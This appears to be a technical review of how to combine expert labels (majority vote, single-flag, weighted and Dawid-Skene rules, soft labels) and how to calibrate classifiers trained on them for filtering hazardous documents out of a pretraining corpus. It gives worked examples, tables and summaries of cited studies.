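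If experts are equally accurate and err equally often on hazardous and harmless documents, a majority vote is optimal only when the prevalence of hazardous documents lies between the error rate and 1 minus the error rate. For experts who are wrong 10% of the time, that range is 10% to 90%. The range doesn't depend on the number of experts, because in the narrowest possible majority all the votes but one cancel out, and the remaining vote has to outweigh the initial odds. A vote from an expert who is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 9. If 1% of documents are hazardous, a one-vote majority for "hazardous" raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, so the document is still probably harmless.

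If the two error rates differ, a document with the narrowest majority for "hazardous" must still be more likely hazardous than not, and one with the narrowest majority for "harmless" must still be more likely harmless than not. In the running example, both conditions hold when between 1.8% and 58.5% of documents are hazardous, so a corpus with 1% hazardous documents falls just outside the range.

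In one simulation by Purificato and colleagues, one item in ten belonged to the rarer class, and labellers correctly labelled 90% of those items but only 60% of the others. The majority vote of three labellers got 67.8% of the labels right. The best possible rule, which at these rates assigns the rarer class only when all three labellers choose it, got 91.5%. However, a rule that never assigned the rarer class would have scored 90%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when the purpose is to find rare items.

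The theorem weights both kinds of error equally. A developer who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm can multiply the initial odds by 20, from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99. This is equivalent to a prevalence of 17%, well inside the range where a majority vote is optimal. The case for majority voting in a hazard filter therefore depends on misses being worse than false alarms, but not enormously worse.

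### A panel with one specialist

Now suppose the experts are no longer equally good, because the documents concern a narrow technique that only one of them has used. This specialist recognises 90% of the hazardous documents, the two generalists recognise 10% each, and all three still have a false positive rate of 5%.

The majority vote now catches only 17% of the hazardous documents, because the specialist nearly always needs a generalist to agree. The single-flag rule catches 92%, and its false positive rate is still 14.3%. Compared with the majority vote, it catches 747 more hazardous documents and raises 13,402 more false alarms. It is therefore the better rule if missing a hazardous document is at least about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas before it had to be 140 times as bad.

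The share of hazardous documents that adjudication catches depends on who reads first. If the specialist is one of the first two readers and the senior expert still has a recall of 95%, adjudication catches 87% of them. If both first readers are generalists, it catches 18%, because they usually agree that a hazardous document is safe.

The single-flag rule is still a wasteful way to use a specialist. The specialist alone would have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Also counting the generalists' flags catches 19 more hazardous documents per 1,000 but nearly triples the false alarms. A developer who knows which expert is the specialist should give that person's vote more weight.

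### Weighted votes

A majority vote counts every expert's vote equally, so it is generally sub-optimal when competence varies (*Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, 2022). *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) discusses weighting votes by competence instead. If experts err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule weights the vote of an expert who is right with probability *p* by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

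Their example is a group of five whose members are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone, while a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under weighting, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Weighting can also let one person decide everything. In a group of three who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best member outweighs the other two combined. If the weakest member improves to 65%, a simple majority vote becomes optimal.

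Hazard labels need two weights per expert, because flags and passes carry different amounts of information. A flag adds ln(recall / false positive rate) to the score, and a pass subtracts ln((1 − false positive rate) / (1 − recall)). The score starts at the logarithm of the initial odds, here ln(1/99), or −4.6. In the specialist example, the specialist's flag adds 2.9 and a generalist's flag adds 0.7, while a generalist's pass subtracts only 0.05. The vote share is one third whether the only flag comes from the specialist or from a generalist, but the document has a 14% chance of being hazardous in the first case and a 0.2% chance in the second.

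A developer rarely knows these error rates and must estimate them, perhaps by testing each expert on documents with known labels. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) show in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that no weighting based on such estimates is best for every possible set of true error rates. A short test can be badly misleading. For example, an expert who gets all ten test documents right would receive an infinite weight and overrule everyone else. For small tests, they analyse a weight equal to the observed share of correct answers minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it cannot take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

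Recall is especially hard to estimate when hazards are rare. If 1% of documents are hazardous, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 50 hazardous ones. Even if the developer knew which they were, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### Estimating error rates from the votes alone

The Dawid-Skene model does not need a test with known answers. Its authors developed it to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. It gives each labeller a separate error rate for each true class. With the votes from the running example, the procedure goes like this:

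1. Take the majority labels as a first guess at the truth. This makes 1,614 of the 100,000 documents hazardous.
2. Treat the guess as correct and calculate the prevalence and each expert's error rates. Prevalence comes out at 1.6%, and each expert has a recall of 77.5% and a false positive rate of 4.6%.
3. Apply Bayes' rule with these figures to get a new probability for every document. A document with one flag gets 1.5% and a document with two gets 53%.
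4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities in place of the first guess, so that a document at 53% counts as 0.53 of a hazardous document. Stop when the figures no longer change.

If the sample is large enough and the model's assumptions hold, the estimates settle at the true values of 1% for prevalence, 80% for recall and 5% for the false positive rate. Documents with two flags then have a 35% probability of being hazardous. The developer can use these probabilities as soft labels or apply a cut-off to get hard ones. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that a fitted Dawid-Skene model is a weighted voting rule. When the experts are equally accurate, as here, its only advantage over counting flags is a better idea of where to put the cut-off. The model is mainly useful when the experts differ in accuracy.

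According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model assumes that labellers behave consistently and that their errors are independent given the true label. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) adds that the model ignores how difficult each item is. Hazard labelling probably violates all of these assumptions. For example, a virologist may be excellent at labelling documents about viruses but mediocre on toxins, yet the basic model gives that person a single recall for all topics. Fitting a separate model to each topic would help, but would leave few hazardous documents in each.

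The procedure can also settle on a poor solution, depending on where it starts. In the specialist example, about 80% of the documents that the majority labels hazardous are harmless. A model that starts from those labels may estimate that the specialist is less reliable than the generalists, particularly if the two generalists tend to make the same mistakes.

Three experts are also the minimum for estimating the model from votes alone. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the prevalence of hazardous documents and each expert's two error rates. This leaves no data to check the model's assumptions. Two experts give only three numbers for five unknowns, so the developer needs information from elsewhere. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human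 labels to set the initial estimates when it applied the method to two language models that classified code comments.

Purificato and colleagues tested Dawid-Skene on real data, with mixed results. On the dataset closest to hazard labelling, which had three labels per item and 12% of items in the rarer class, it got 94.0% of the labels right, compared with 90.5% for the majority vote. On a balanced dataset with two classes, it got 50.2% right, no better than chance, while the majority vote got 88.7%. A score that low suggests that the fitting went wrong, so it is weak evidence of how the model performs when the fitting works. A different method, which repeatedly re-estimates each labeller's weight, did at least as well as the majority vote on all ten of their real and simulated datasets. Weighting therefore looks worthwhile, but a developer should check the result against some documents with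 trusted labels.

### Adding more experts

The classic argument for larger panels is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Hazard labels need a stronger version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) also sets out. Experts must be right more than half the time on hazardous documents and, separately, on harmless ones. If 1% of documents are hazardous, an expert who never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but a panel of such experts would miss every hazardous document, whatever its size.

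The experts in the running example meet the stronger condition. With five of them instead of three, the majority's recall rises from 89.6% to 94.2% and its false positive rate falls from 0.7% to 0.1%. In the specialist example, the generalists fail the condition, and adding two more cuts the majority's recall from 17% to 5%.

Under the single-flag rule, each additional expert adds false alarms. Going from three experts to five raises recall from 99.2% to 99.97%, but also raises the false positive rate from 14.3% to 22.6%. At 1% prevalence, labeling a document hazardous on one flag out of five is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

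The required number of flags should therefore rise with the size of the panel, but more slowly than the panel itself, as Sah and Stiglitz found. Requiring two flags out of five gives a recall of 99.3% and a false positive rate of 2.3%. This is a higher recall than requiring one flag out of three, with less than a sixth of the false positives. A developer who wants very high recall and can afford five readings per document should choose the two-flag rule over the single-flag rule.

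In *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) make a general case for such intermediate rules, which they call quorums. If the running example had a very large panel of independent experts, about 80% of them would flag each hazardous document and about 5% would flag each harmless one. Any cut-off between 5% and 80% would separate the two kinds of document almost perfectly, and a majority vote's 50% cut-off is in that range. If only 40% of the experts flagged each hazardous document, a majority vote would miss nearly all of the hazardous documents, but a quorum of 20% would still work.

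*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* tested quorums on radiologists' readings of mammograms. The radiologists had an average recall of 76% and an average false positive rate of 34%. Even a quorum with its cut-off halfway between these two rates outperformed individual readers. Choosing the cut-off on half of the mammograms and testing it on the other half improved the results further. A developer could tune a quorum for hazard labels in the same way, given enough documents with a trusted reference standard.

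### When experts make the same mistakes

All these gains depend on independent errors, and keeping experts apart does not guarantee independence. Experts who never talk to each other may still share the same training, follow the same vague guidelines and read the same misleading abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such common causes are abundant and usually make errors more alike.

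Every expert reads the same document, so their hazard labels share a common cause. Dietrich and List (2004) model this situation for juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their model, the evidence would sometimes mislead even an ideal observer, and jurors then tend to be wrong together. Adding jurors corrects individual misreadings but not misleading evidence, so however large the jury, the majority's chance of being right cannot exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

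To adapt their formula to the running example, suppose that 10% of hazardous documents look harmless to a careful reader, perhaps because the dangerous step is clear only to someone who knows an earlier paper, and that 2% of harmless documents look hazardous. Individual misreadings cause the remaining errors, so that each expert still has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Rule (three experts) | Recall, independent errors | Recall, shared errors | False positive rate, independent | False positive rate, shared | Precision, independent | Precision, shared |
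|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single flag | 99.2% | 93.1% | 14.3% | 10.9% | 7% | 8% |
| Majority | 89.6% | 86.6% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 56% | 28% |
| Unanimity | 51.2% | 60.3% | 0.01% | 1.8% | 98% | 25% |

When experts share errors, the single-flag rule misses 69 hazardous documents per 1,000 instead of 8, because when one expert overlooks a hazard, the others are more likely to overlook it too. The stricter rules lose most of their precision, and even a document flagged by all three experts now has only a 25% chance of being hazardous. The choice between the majority and single-flag rules hardly changes, though, because the single-flag rule is still better only when a missed hazard is at least about 130 times as harmful as a false alarm.

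A larger panel would not help much. With these figures, the majority's recall could never exceed 90%, and its false positive rate could never fall below 2%. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts a correlated group is equivalent to: *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*), where *J* is the number of experts and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no rules. On hazardous documents, the correlation in this example is about 0.32, so three experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 3.2.

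Dawid-Skene is vulnerable for the same reason. It treats agreement as evidence of truth, so it overestimates the accuracy of experts who make the same mistakes and assigns too much confidence to the labels they agree on. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose judgments are correlated, taking one verdict from each group, and weighting the groups as if they were individuals. For example, two virologists from the same laboratory would share one vote.

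Adjudication can correct an error shared by all the first readers only if the document reaches the adjudicator and the adjudicator knows something the readers did not. Experts who make the same mistake do not disagree, so their shared error does not trigger adjudication. A developer could also send the adjudicator a random sample of documents on which the experts agreed. At 1% prevalence, most of the sample would be harmless, but it would give the developer some estimate of how often the whole panel is wrong.

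## What a classifier learns from combined labels in theory

A classifier trained on many similar documents, some labelled hazardous and some not, learns how often documents of that kind get the label. Some labelling errors therefore average out during training, and others shift the scores in a way that can be corrected by changing the threshold.

### One ranking on three scales

Let *q* be the chance that a randomly chosen expert would flag a given document. *q* might be 0.95 for an obvious weapons protocol, one third for a contested methods paper and close to 0 for a cake recipe. Suppose the classifier is ideal, meaning that it has unlimited training data and can work out *q* from the text.

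Under cross-entropy, the average penalty for documents of one kind is lowest when their score equals their average target. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) state that, for any number of classes, the penalty has a single minimum, where the predicted shares equal the annotators' shares.

With three experts, the average target depends on the rule:

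- Soft labels: *q*
- Majority vote: 3*q*² − 2*q*³, the chance that at least two of the three flag the document
- Single-flag rule: 1 − (1 − *q*)³, the chance that at least one does

| Chance that an expert flags it (*q*) | Soft-label score | Majority score | Single-flag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
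| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Each score rises with *q*, so all three classifiers rank the documents in the same order. A single-flag classifier with a threshold of 0.5 removes every document with a *q* above 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.21. A soft-label classifier with a threshold of 0.21 and a majority classifier with a threshold of 0.11 remove the same documents, so all three have the same recall and collateral removal.

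The three classifiers will differ greatly when compared at a threshold of 0.5, but in the ideal case these differences come entirely from the choice of threshold. A fair comparison sets each classifier's threshold so that all three have the same false positive rate.

The formulas assume that the experts are drawn at random from a large pool and do not confer, but not that they are right. If a misleading abstract fools most experts, *q* is low for that document, and all three classifiers will give it a low score.

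Adjudication is different because it adds a judgment that *q* may not reflect. Suppose two readers come from the pool and a senior expert, who would flag the document with probability *a*, settles any split. The ideal score is then *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*a*. Because *a* need not follow *q*, this score can rank documents differently than *q* does. For example, a document with *q* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.95 scores 0.62, while one with *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.3 scores 0.40.

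### When the rankings differ

Real classifiers have limited data. Suppose a developer estimates *q* for some kind of document from the labels of many similar examples. Hard labels, unlike soft ones, discard the exact number of flags, so the developer needs more documents to compensate:

| True *q* | Documents needed with majority labels | Documents needed with single-flag labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6 times as many as with soft labels | 1.05 times as many |
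| 0.21 | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.50 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |

These figures come from the standard large-sample formula for the error of an estimated proportion. They suggest that a developer who plans to use a low threshold should avoid majority labels, because a majority vote discards lone flags, which provide nearly all the evidence about documents with a low *q*. Single-flag labels lose very little in that range.

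Three votes per document still only roughly show how contested it is. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that a model can match the spread of human votes with a few annotators per item, but that ranking items by their uncertainty takes many.

A **poorly fitting model** can also change the order. A small classifier may be unable to distinguish some documents that experts distinguish easily. Take one group of contested papers, each with a *q* of one third, and another group in which every expert would flag 40% of the papers and no expert would flag the rest. If the classifier cannot tell the papers within a group apart, it gives each group a single score:

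| Group | Soft labels | Majority vote | Single-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contested, *q* = 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 40% unanimous hazards, 60% unanimously harmless | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the single-flag classifier removes the contested papers and keeps the group containing the unanimous hazards. No threshold would make it remove that group and keep the contested papers. The other two classifiers rank the group with the unanimous hazards above the contested papers, which most developers would probably prefer.

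**Different specialisms** matter when the same experts, or the same mix of experts, label every document. In the earlier example, the specialist flags a hazardous document with probability 0.9 and the two generalists each flag it with probability 0.1. The document's soft-label, majority and single-flag scores are 0.37, 0.17 and 0.92. A document that each of the three experts would flag with probability 0.4 scores 0.40, 0.35 and 0.78 respectively. Only the single-flag classifier ranks the specialist's document higher. If the developer instead drew three experts at random from a large mixed pool for each document, the formulas in *q* would still hold, but many panels would have no specialist.

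**Unequal numbers of experts** distort hard labels. Under the single-flag rule, a document with a *q* of 0.15 and five experts is labeled "hazardous" 56% of the time, while a document with a *q* of 0.4 and one expert is labeled "hazardous" 40% of the time. This does not affect the ranking if the number of experts is unrelated to the text, because the classifier then averages over the number of experts in the same way for every document. But developers have good reason to send suspicious documents to more experts, and a single-flag classifier would then learn to give higher scores to the kinds of text that get extra experts. Soft labels avoid this problem because the expected vote share is *q* for any number of experts, but shares from fewer experts are noisier and should count for less in training.

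### More experts and more extreme scores

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026, first posted in 2022) replaces the ideal classifier with one that must learn from a finite sample. In its basic model, a list of numbers describes each document, and a weighted sum of those numbers, *z*, measures how far the document is from the line between the two classes. Every labeller uses the same weights and flags the document with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Labellers therefore nearly always agree about documents far from the line and often disagree about those close to it.

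They compare two ways of estimating the weights by logistic regression, which fits the same S-shaped curve. One uses all *m* labels for each document, and the other uses only the majority label. For a yes-or-no label, using all the labels is equivalent to training on the vote share, because the average of the cross-entropy penalties for the separate labels equals the penalty for the vote share. In practice the results can differ. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that supplying votes separately worked better than using the vote share when each item had few votes.

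Given enough documents, regression on all the labels recovers the true weights. Regression on majority labels gets their proportions right but makes them all too large, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of *m*. The ranking depends only on the proportions, so it is still correct, as in the ideal case, but the larger weights make the scores too extreme.

The square root arises because the share of flags in a panel of *m* experts typically varies by about 1/√*m*, so the majority is in doubt only when *q* is within about that distance of one half. As the panel grows, this range narrows and the curve from 0 to 1 steepens. A document with a *q* of 0.6 gets an ideal majority score of 0.65 from three experts and 0.85 from 25, while one with a *q* of 0.4 gets 0.35 and 0.15. Majority labels therefore exaggerate certainty in both directions. In a hazard filter, most contested documents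 probably have a *q* below one half, so the main effect is to push their scores towards 0.

A developer who knows the panel size can undo this, but Cheng and colleagues prove that it cannot be inferred from majority labels alone. Any panel size can produce the same majority labels if the labellers' curve has the right shape. In the ideal case, for example, a majority score of 0.26 corresponds to a *q* of 0.26 with one expert, 0.33 with three and 0.37 with five. If a publisher releases only majority labels, users therefore cannot recover the vote shares unless the publisher also says how many people voted and users assume something about how they voted.

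Using all the labels also makes learning faster. In the basic model, with *m* labellers per document, the variance of the estimated direction, which determines the ranking, is proportional to 1/*m* with all the labels and 1/√*m* with majority labels. Ignoring constant factors, nine labellers would therefore cut the variance to about a ninth of its one-labeller value with all the labels, and to about a third with majority labels. The advantage depends on how many documents are near the line between the classes. If labellers are close to guessing on most documents, voting removes noise and the two methods perform almost equally well. If most documents are easy, majority labels can separate the classes so cleanly that logistic regression becomes unstable.

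Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, appear to find the opposite. Their theory favours separate labels when labellers are often wrong, when there are few of them or when the training sample is small, and combined labels otherwise. The two papers model disagreement differently. In Wei and colleagues' model, a labeller's error rate depends only on the true class, so disagreement carries no information about how borderline a document is, and voting can remove it with little loss. In Cheng and colleagues' model, a split vote shows that a document is borderline, and voting discards that information. Wei and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide if the experts split mainly because of slips, and Cheng and colleagues' is more relevant if they split because documents are borderline. However, Wei and colleagues compare upper limits on the error of each method, not the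 errors themselves.

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels. Using all the labels gave lower classification error and better calibration than using the majority label. They also tested 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each. More than 80% of these images had unanimous labels, and the two methods hardly differed on the full set. Using all the labels clearly helped only on the hardest 441 images, where no more than 90% of labellers agreed. A pretraining corpus also consists mostly of easy documents, so overall accuracy would probably hide any benefit from using all the labels, and a developer would have to test on contested documents to see it.

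### When the model of the experts is wrong

The faster learning depends on having the right curve. If the regression assumes the wrong relationship between *z* and the chance of a flag, the variance with all the labels stops shrinking as *m* grows. With majority labels, it still falls in proportion to 1/√*m*, even if the labellers all have different curves. Regression on all the labels is fitted to the exact vote shares, so an incorrect curve causes errors that more votes cannot remove. A large majority mostly shows which side of the line a document is on, which hardly depends on the curve's shape.

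This argument supports majority vote, but it relies on an assumption that matters for hazard labels. In the model, every labeller, however unreliable, is more likely to be right than wrong about every document that isn't exactly on the line. The generalists in the specialist example violate this assumption. Majority vote is robust to mistakes about how steeply experts' opinions change near the line, but not to a panel whose members mostly draw the line in the wrong place.

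A third option is to estimate each labeller's curve and then fit the classifier to all the labels. In the simplest version, labeller *j* flags a document with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−α*z*)), where α measures that labeller's skill and ranges from 0 for a labeller who guesses to very large values for one who is almost always right. Cheng and colleagues show that if the skill estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, the variance again falls in proportion to 1/*m*. In a test with simulated labellers, training on the probabilities from a fitted Dawid-Skene model gave fewer errors than training on majority labels. Using all the individual labels with the correct model gave fewer still.

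### A random expert's vote or the truth

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, seem to contradict Cheng and colleagues about which labels produce trustworthy probabilities. They used 39 datasets, on subjects such as images, sentiment and toxic comments, in which each item had labels from several people and a reference label. They treated each method's output as a probability that the item's label was correct. Vote shares were underconfident, meaning that labels with 70% of the vote, for example, were right more than 70% of the time. Dawid-Skene was overconfident. The average ECE was 12.0% for vote shares and 13.6% for Dawid-Skene.

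Cheng and colleagues measure calibration against the share of labellers who would flag the item, while Singer and colleagues measure it against the chance that the reference label is positive. If experts are right 80% of the time on every document, a hazardous document has a *q* of 0.8. A score of 0.8 then matches the chance that the next expert will flag the document, but it understates the chance that the document is hazardous, which a large panel would establish almost beyond doubt. A score near 1 would reflect that near-certainty but overstate the chance that the next expert will flag the document.

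Singer and colleagues prove that this mismatch is hard to avoid. As a panel grows, the share of votes for the correct label settles at the average accuracy of its members, while the majority can become almost certain to be right. Vote shares therefore become calibrated to the truth only if the average accuracy of labellers, weighted by influence, approaches 100%. Bayes' rule with the correct prevalence and error rates is perfectly calibrated for a panel of any size. Dawid-Skene is designed to approximate that calculation. Shared errors are a likely reason for its overconfidence, but Singer and colleagues' theory cannot confirm this because it assumes independence.

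Vote shares can be underconfident and still overstate hazard. Singer and colleagues measure confidence in whichever label has more votes, and when hazards are rare that label is usually "harmless". In the running example, documents flagged by one of three experts are 12 times as common as documents flagged by two. Across both groups, the majority label gets 67% of the votes but is right 95% of the time, so the vote shares look underconfident. Yet the chance of being hazardous is only 0.7% for documents with one flag and 35% for those with two, well below the 33% and 67% of experts who flagged them.

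This matters when a developer sets a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should remove every document with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being hazardous. That threshold is correct only for scores calibrated to the truth. Applied to soft-label scores, it would remove any document that more than about 4.8% of experts would flag, even though in the running example an expert flags 5% of harmless documents.

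The better target depends on what the disagreement means. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, a classifier should learn the distribution of their votes. This suits disagreement about how much risk to tolerate better than factual disagreement, since whether a protocol works does not depend on how many virologists think it does. A developer who wants to estimate the probability of a factual hazard can still train on soft labels, but must then convert the classifier's scores to that probability using a sample of documents with trusted labels.

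### Measuring calibration when experts disagree

Researchers usually test calibration by comparing a classifier's scores with majority labels. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this can penalise a perfect prediction of human votes. They used sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. An imaginary classifier that reports the exact vote shares always picks the majority answer, so its accuracy is 100%. Because people disagree, its average confidence is only about 75%, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary language model was right on only 74% of the pairs but had a better ECE of 0.14.

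Correcting scores against majority labels can make the problem worse. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every score's log-odds by a single constant. It reduced the language model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer individual predictions were close to perfect. In an artificial example by Tao and colleagues, 70% of annotators chose one label for every item in an ambiguous group. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against a randomly chosen annotator's label from 6.3% to 9.6%. (Confusingly, Tao and colleagues call the random annotator's label the "true label".)

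Baan and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with vote shares item by item. For a hazard label, the error would be the gap between a document's score and its vote share. This works with 100 votes but not with three. If *q* is one third and the classifier correctly gives a score of 0.33, three votes can only produce a share of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the average gap will be about 0.20. That gap is due to the small size of the panel and doesn't measure the classifier's error.

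With small panels, it is better to group documents by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its votes that are flags, because random variation then averages out across documents. Even one vote per document can be enough to correct the scores. Tao and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to one randomly drawn label per image, using the same 10,000 images as Cheng and colleagues, and got an ECE of 1.5% against random annotators. Fitting it to all of the roughly 51 labels per image gave the same result, while fitting it to majority labels gave 4.3%. A developer who wants scores to predict experts' votes may therefore make better use of time by having one randomly assigned expert label each of many held-out documents than by having full panels label a few.

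### Labels with many false flags

Of the documents that the single-flag rule labeled hazardous, 93% were harmless. A classifier can still learn from such labels if the false flags fall at random on harmless documents. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the simplest case, in which every label has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong. The noise changes the measured error rates of the candidate classifiers but preserves their expected ranking, so the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is also expected to be the most accurate on the true ones.

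Hazard labels are usually wrong at different rates for hazardous and harmless documents. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse this asymmetric case. Let *η* be the chance that a document is truly hazardous given its text, *f* the labels' false positive rate and *r* their recall. An ideal classifier trained on the noisy labels gives a score of

*f* + (*r* − *f*)*η*.

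This is a straight line that rises with *η* if hazardous documents get flagged more often than harmless ones, so the ranking is correct and only the threshold has to change. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the right threshold is (*r* + *f*)/2 instead of 0.5, or 0.57 for the single-flag labels in the running example.

The same formula gives thresholds for unequal costs. Natarajan and colleagues (2018) extend their theory to such cases in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*. For the three experts in the running example:

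| Labels | Score if certainly harmless | Score if certainly hazardous | Threshold if a miss is 20 times as bad | Threshold if a miss is 140 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| Majority vote | 0.007 | 0.896 | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Single flag | 0.143 | 0.992 | 0.183 | 0.149 |

Under the single-flag rule, no document can score below 0.143, because 14.3% of harmless documents get a mistaken flag from at least one expert. A developer who set a threshold of 0.1 to be cautious would delete the entire corpus. As the last column shows, the right threshold is only 0.006 above the score of a certainly harmless document, so a small error in the scores could remove a lot of harmless text. False flags therefore make low thresholds harder to use in practice, even when the theoretical ranking is perfect.

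A developer can instead make the correction during training by giving hazardous and harmless labels different weights. For the single-flag labels with equal costs, the formula weights documents labelled hazardous at 0.43 and those labelled harmless at 0.57, because a flag is less trustworthy than a unanimous pass. Natarajan and colleagues did not need to know the error rates in their experiments, because the method has a single setting that a developer can tune. On artificial data, their methods reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong.

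All of this assumes that every harmless document is equally likely to be falsely flagged, but experts are far more likely to flag a harmless virology paper than a cake recipe. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) also treats label noise that varies by item as closer to realistic annotation mistakes than noise that depends only on the class. If the false flags cluster on virology papers, the classifier learns to treat such papers as hazardous, and changing the threshold for the whole corpus does not correct that.

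Suppose each expert has a 0.30 probability of flagging a harmless virology methods paper and a 0.25 probability of flagging one kind of well-disguised hazard. The methods papers score higher under soft labels (0.30 against 0.25), majority vote (0.22 against 0.16) and the single-flag rule (0.66 against 0.58), so no threshold can catch the disguised hazards without deleting the methods papers. Adjudication could reverse the order if the senior expert can tell the two apart. If that expert has the 95% recall and 1% false positive rate assumed earlier, the disguised hazards would score 0.42 and the methods papers 0.09.

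## Training experiments with majority labels, soft labels and per-expert models

In theory, majority and soft labels teach an ideal classifier to rank documents in the same order, though the scores mean different things. Training experiments mostly fit that prediction. Soft labels bring a classifier's scores closer to how people vote and usually change its accuracy little. The experiments used photographs, tweets, hate speech and similar material, not hazardous documents. Few report recall on the rarer class, which is the measure a filter developer most needs.

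### Photographs with fifty votes each

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used the same 10,000 small photographs, with about 50 labels each, that Cheng and colleagues used to test their theory. They trained an image classifier from scratch on 80% of the photographs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The classifier got 85.7% of the test images right with majority labels and 86.9% with soft labels. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.070 with majority labels and 0.019 with soft labels. The difference in accuracy is about as large as the typical variation in accuracy between runs, while the difference in ECE is roughly ten times the typical variation in ECE.

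The improvement in calibration seems to come from the votes themselves. Label smoothing, a standard technique that moves every hard label slightly away from 0 and 1 regardless of how people voted, reduced the ECE only to 0.060. Mixup, another standard technique, trains on blends of two images. It gave the highest accuracy (88.2%) but the worst calibration (0.098), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would do better with mixup than with soft labels.

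The photographs show ten equally common kinds of object, and the study doesn't report recall for any of them. The study provides good evidence about calibration but none about finding rare items.

### Supplying the votes one at a time

If a third of all experts would flag a paper, the vote share in a panel of three will match that figure only 44% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested a method they call multipass for training on such sparse votes.

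Training runs for 200 rounds, each covering the whole dataset. In each round, multipass uses the next of an item's votes as a hard label. A paper that one of three experts flagged would count as hazardous in one round out of three, so its average penalty would be the same as with a soft label of 0.33.

To imitate small panels, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew between 5 and 50 votes at random for each photograph. They then measured the cross-entropy between the classifier's scores and the full set of votes, where lower is better:

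| Votes per photograph | Soft labels | One vote at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 |

With majority labels based on all the votes, the classifier scored 0.728. The classifier therefore learned more about how people vote from five votes per photograph, given separately or as a share, than from the majority verdict of fifty people.

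Sampling error is the most likely reason separate votes did better than soft labels. A share calculated from five votes depends partly on chance, and a classifier that sees the same share in every round can memorise the resulting error along with the signal. If the label keeps changing, the classifier has to rely more on what similar items have in common. The advantage was greater for photographs whose sampled votes differed more from the full set, which fits this explanation, although the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16). Training on separate votes also led to a "flatter" solution, in which small changes to the classifier's weights affected its errors less. Researchers often associate flatness with better performance on new data, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did not show that it caused the improvement here.

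The explanation is incomplete, because the advantage did not shrink as the number of sampled votes rose from 5 to 50. It largely disappeared only when the classifier had all the original votes. Each figure in the table also comes from just five runs, too few for any single difference to remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The runs were noisy enough that soft labels did worse with 50 votes than with 25.

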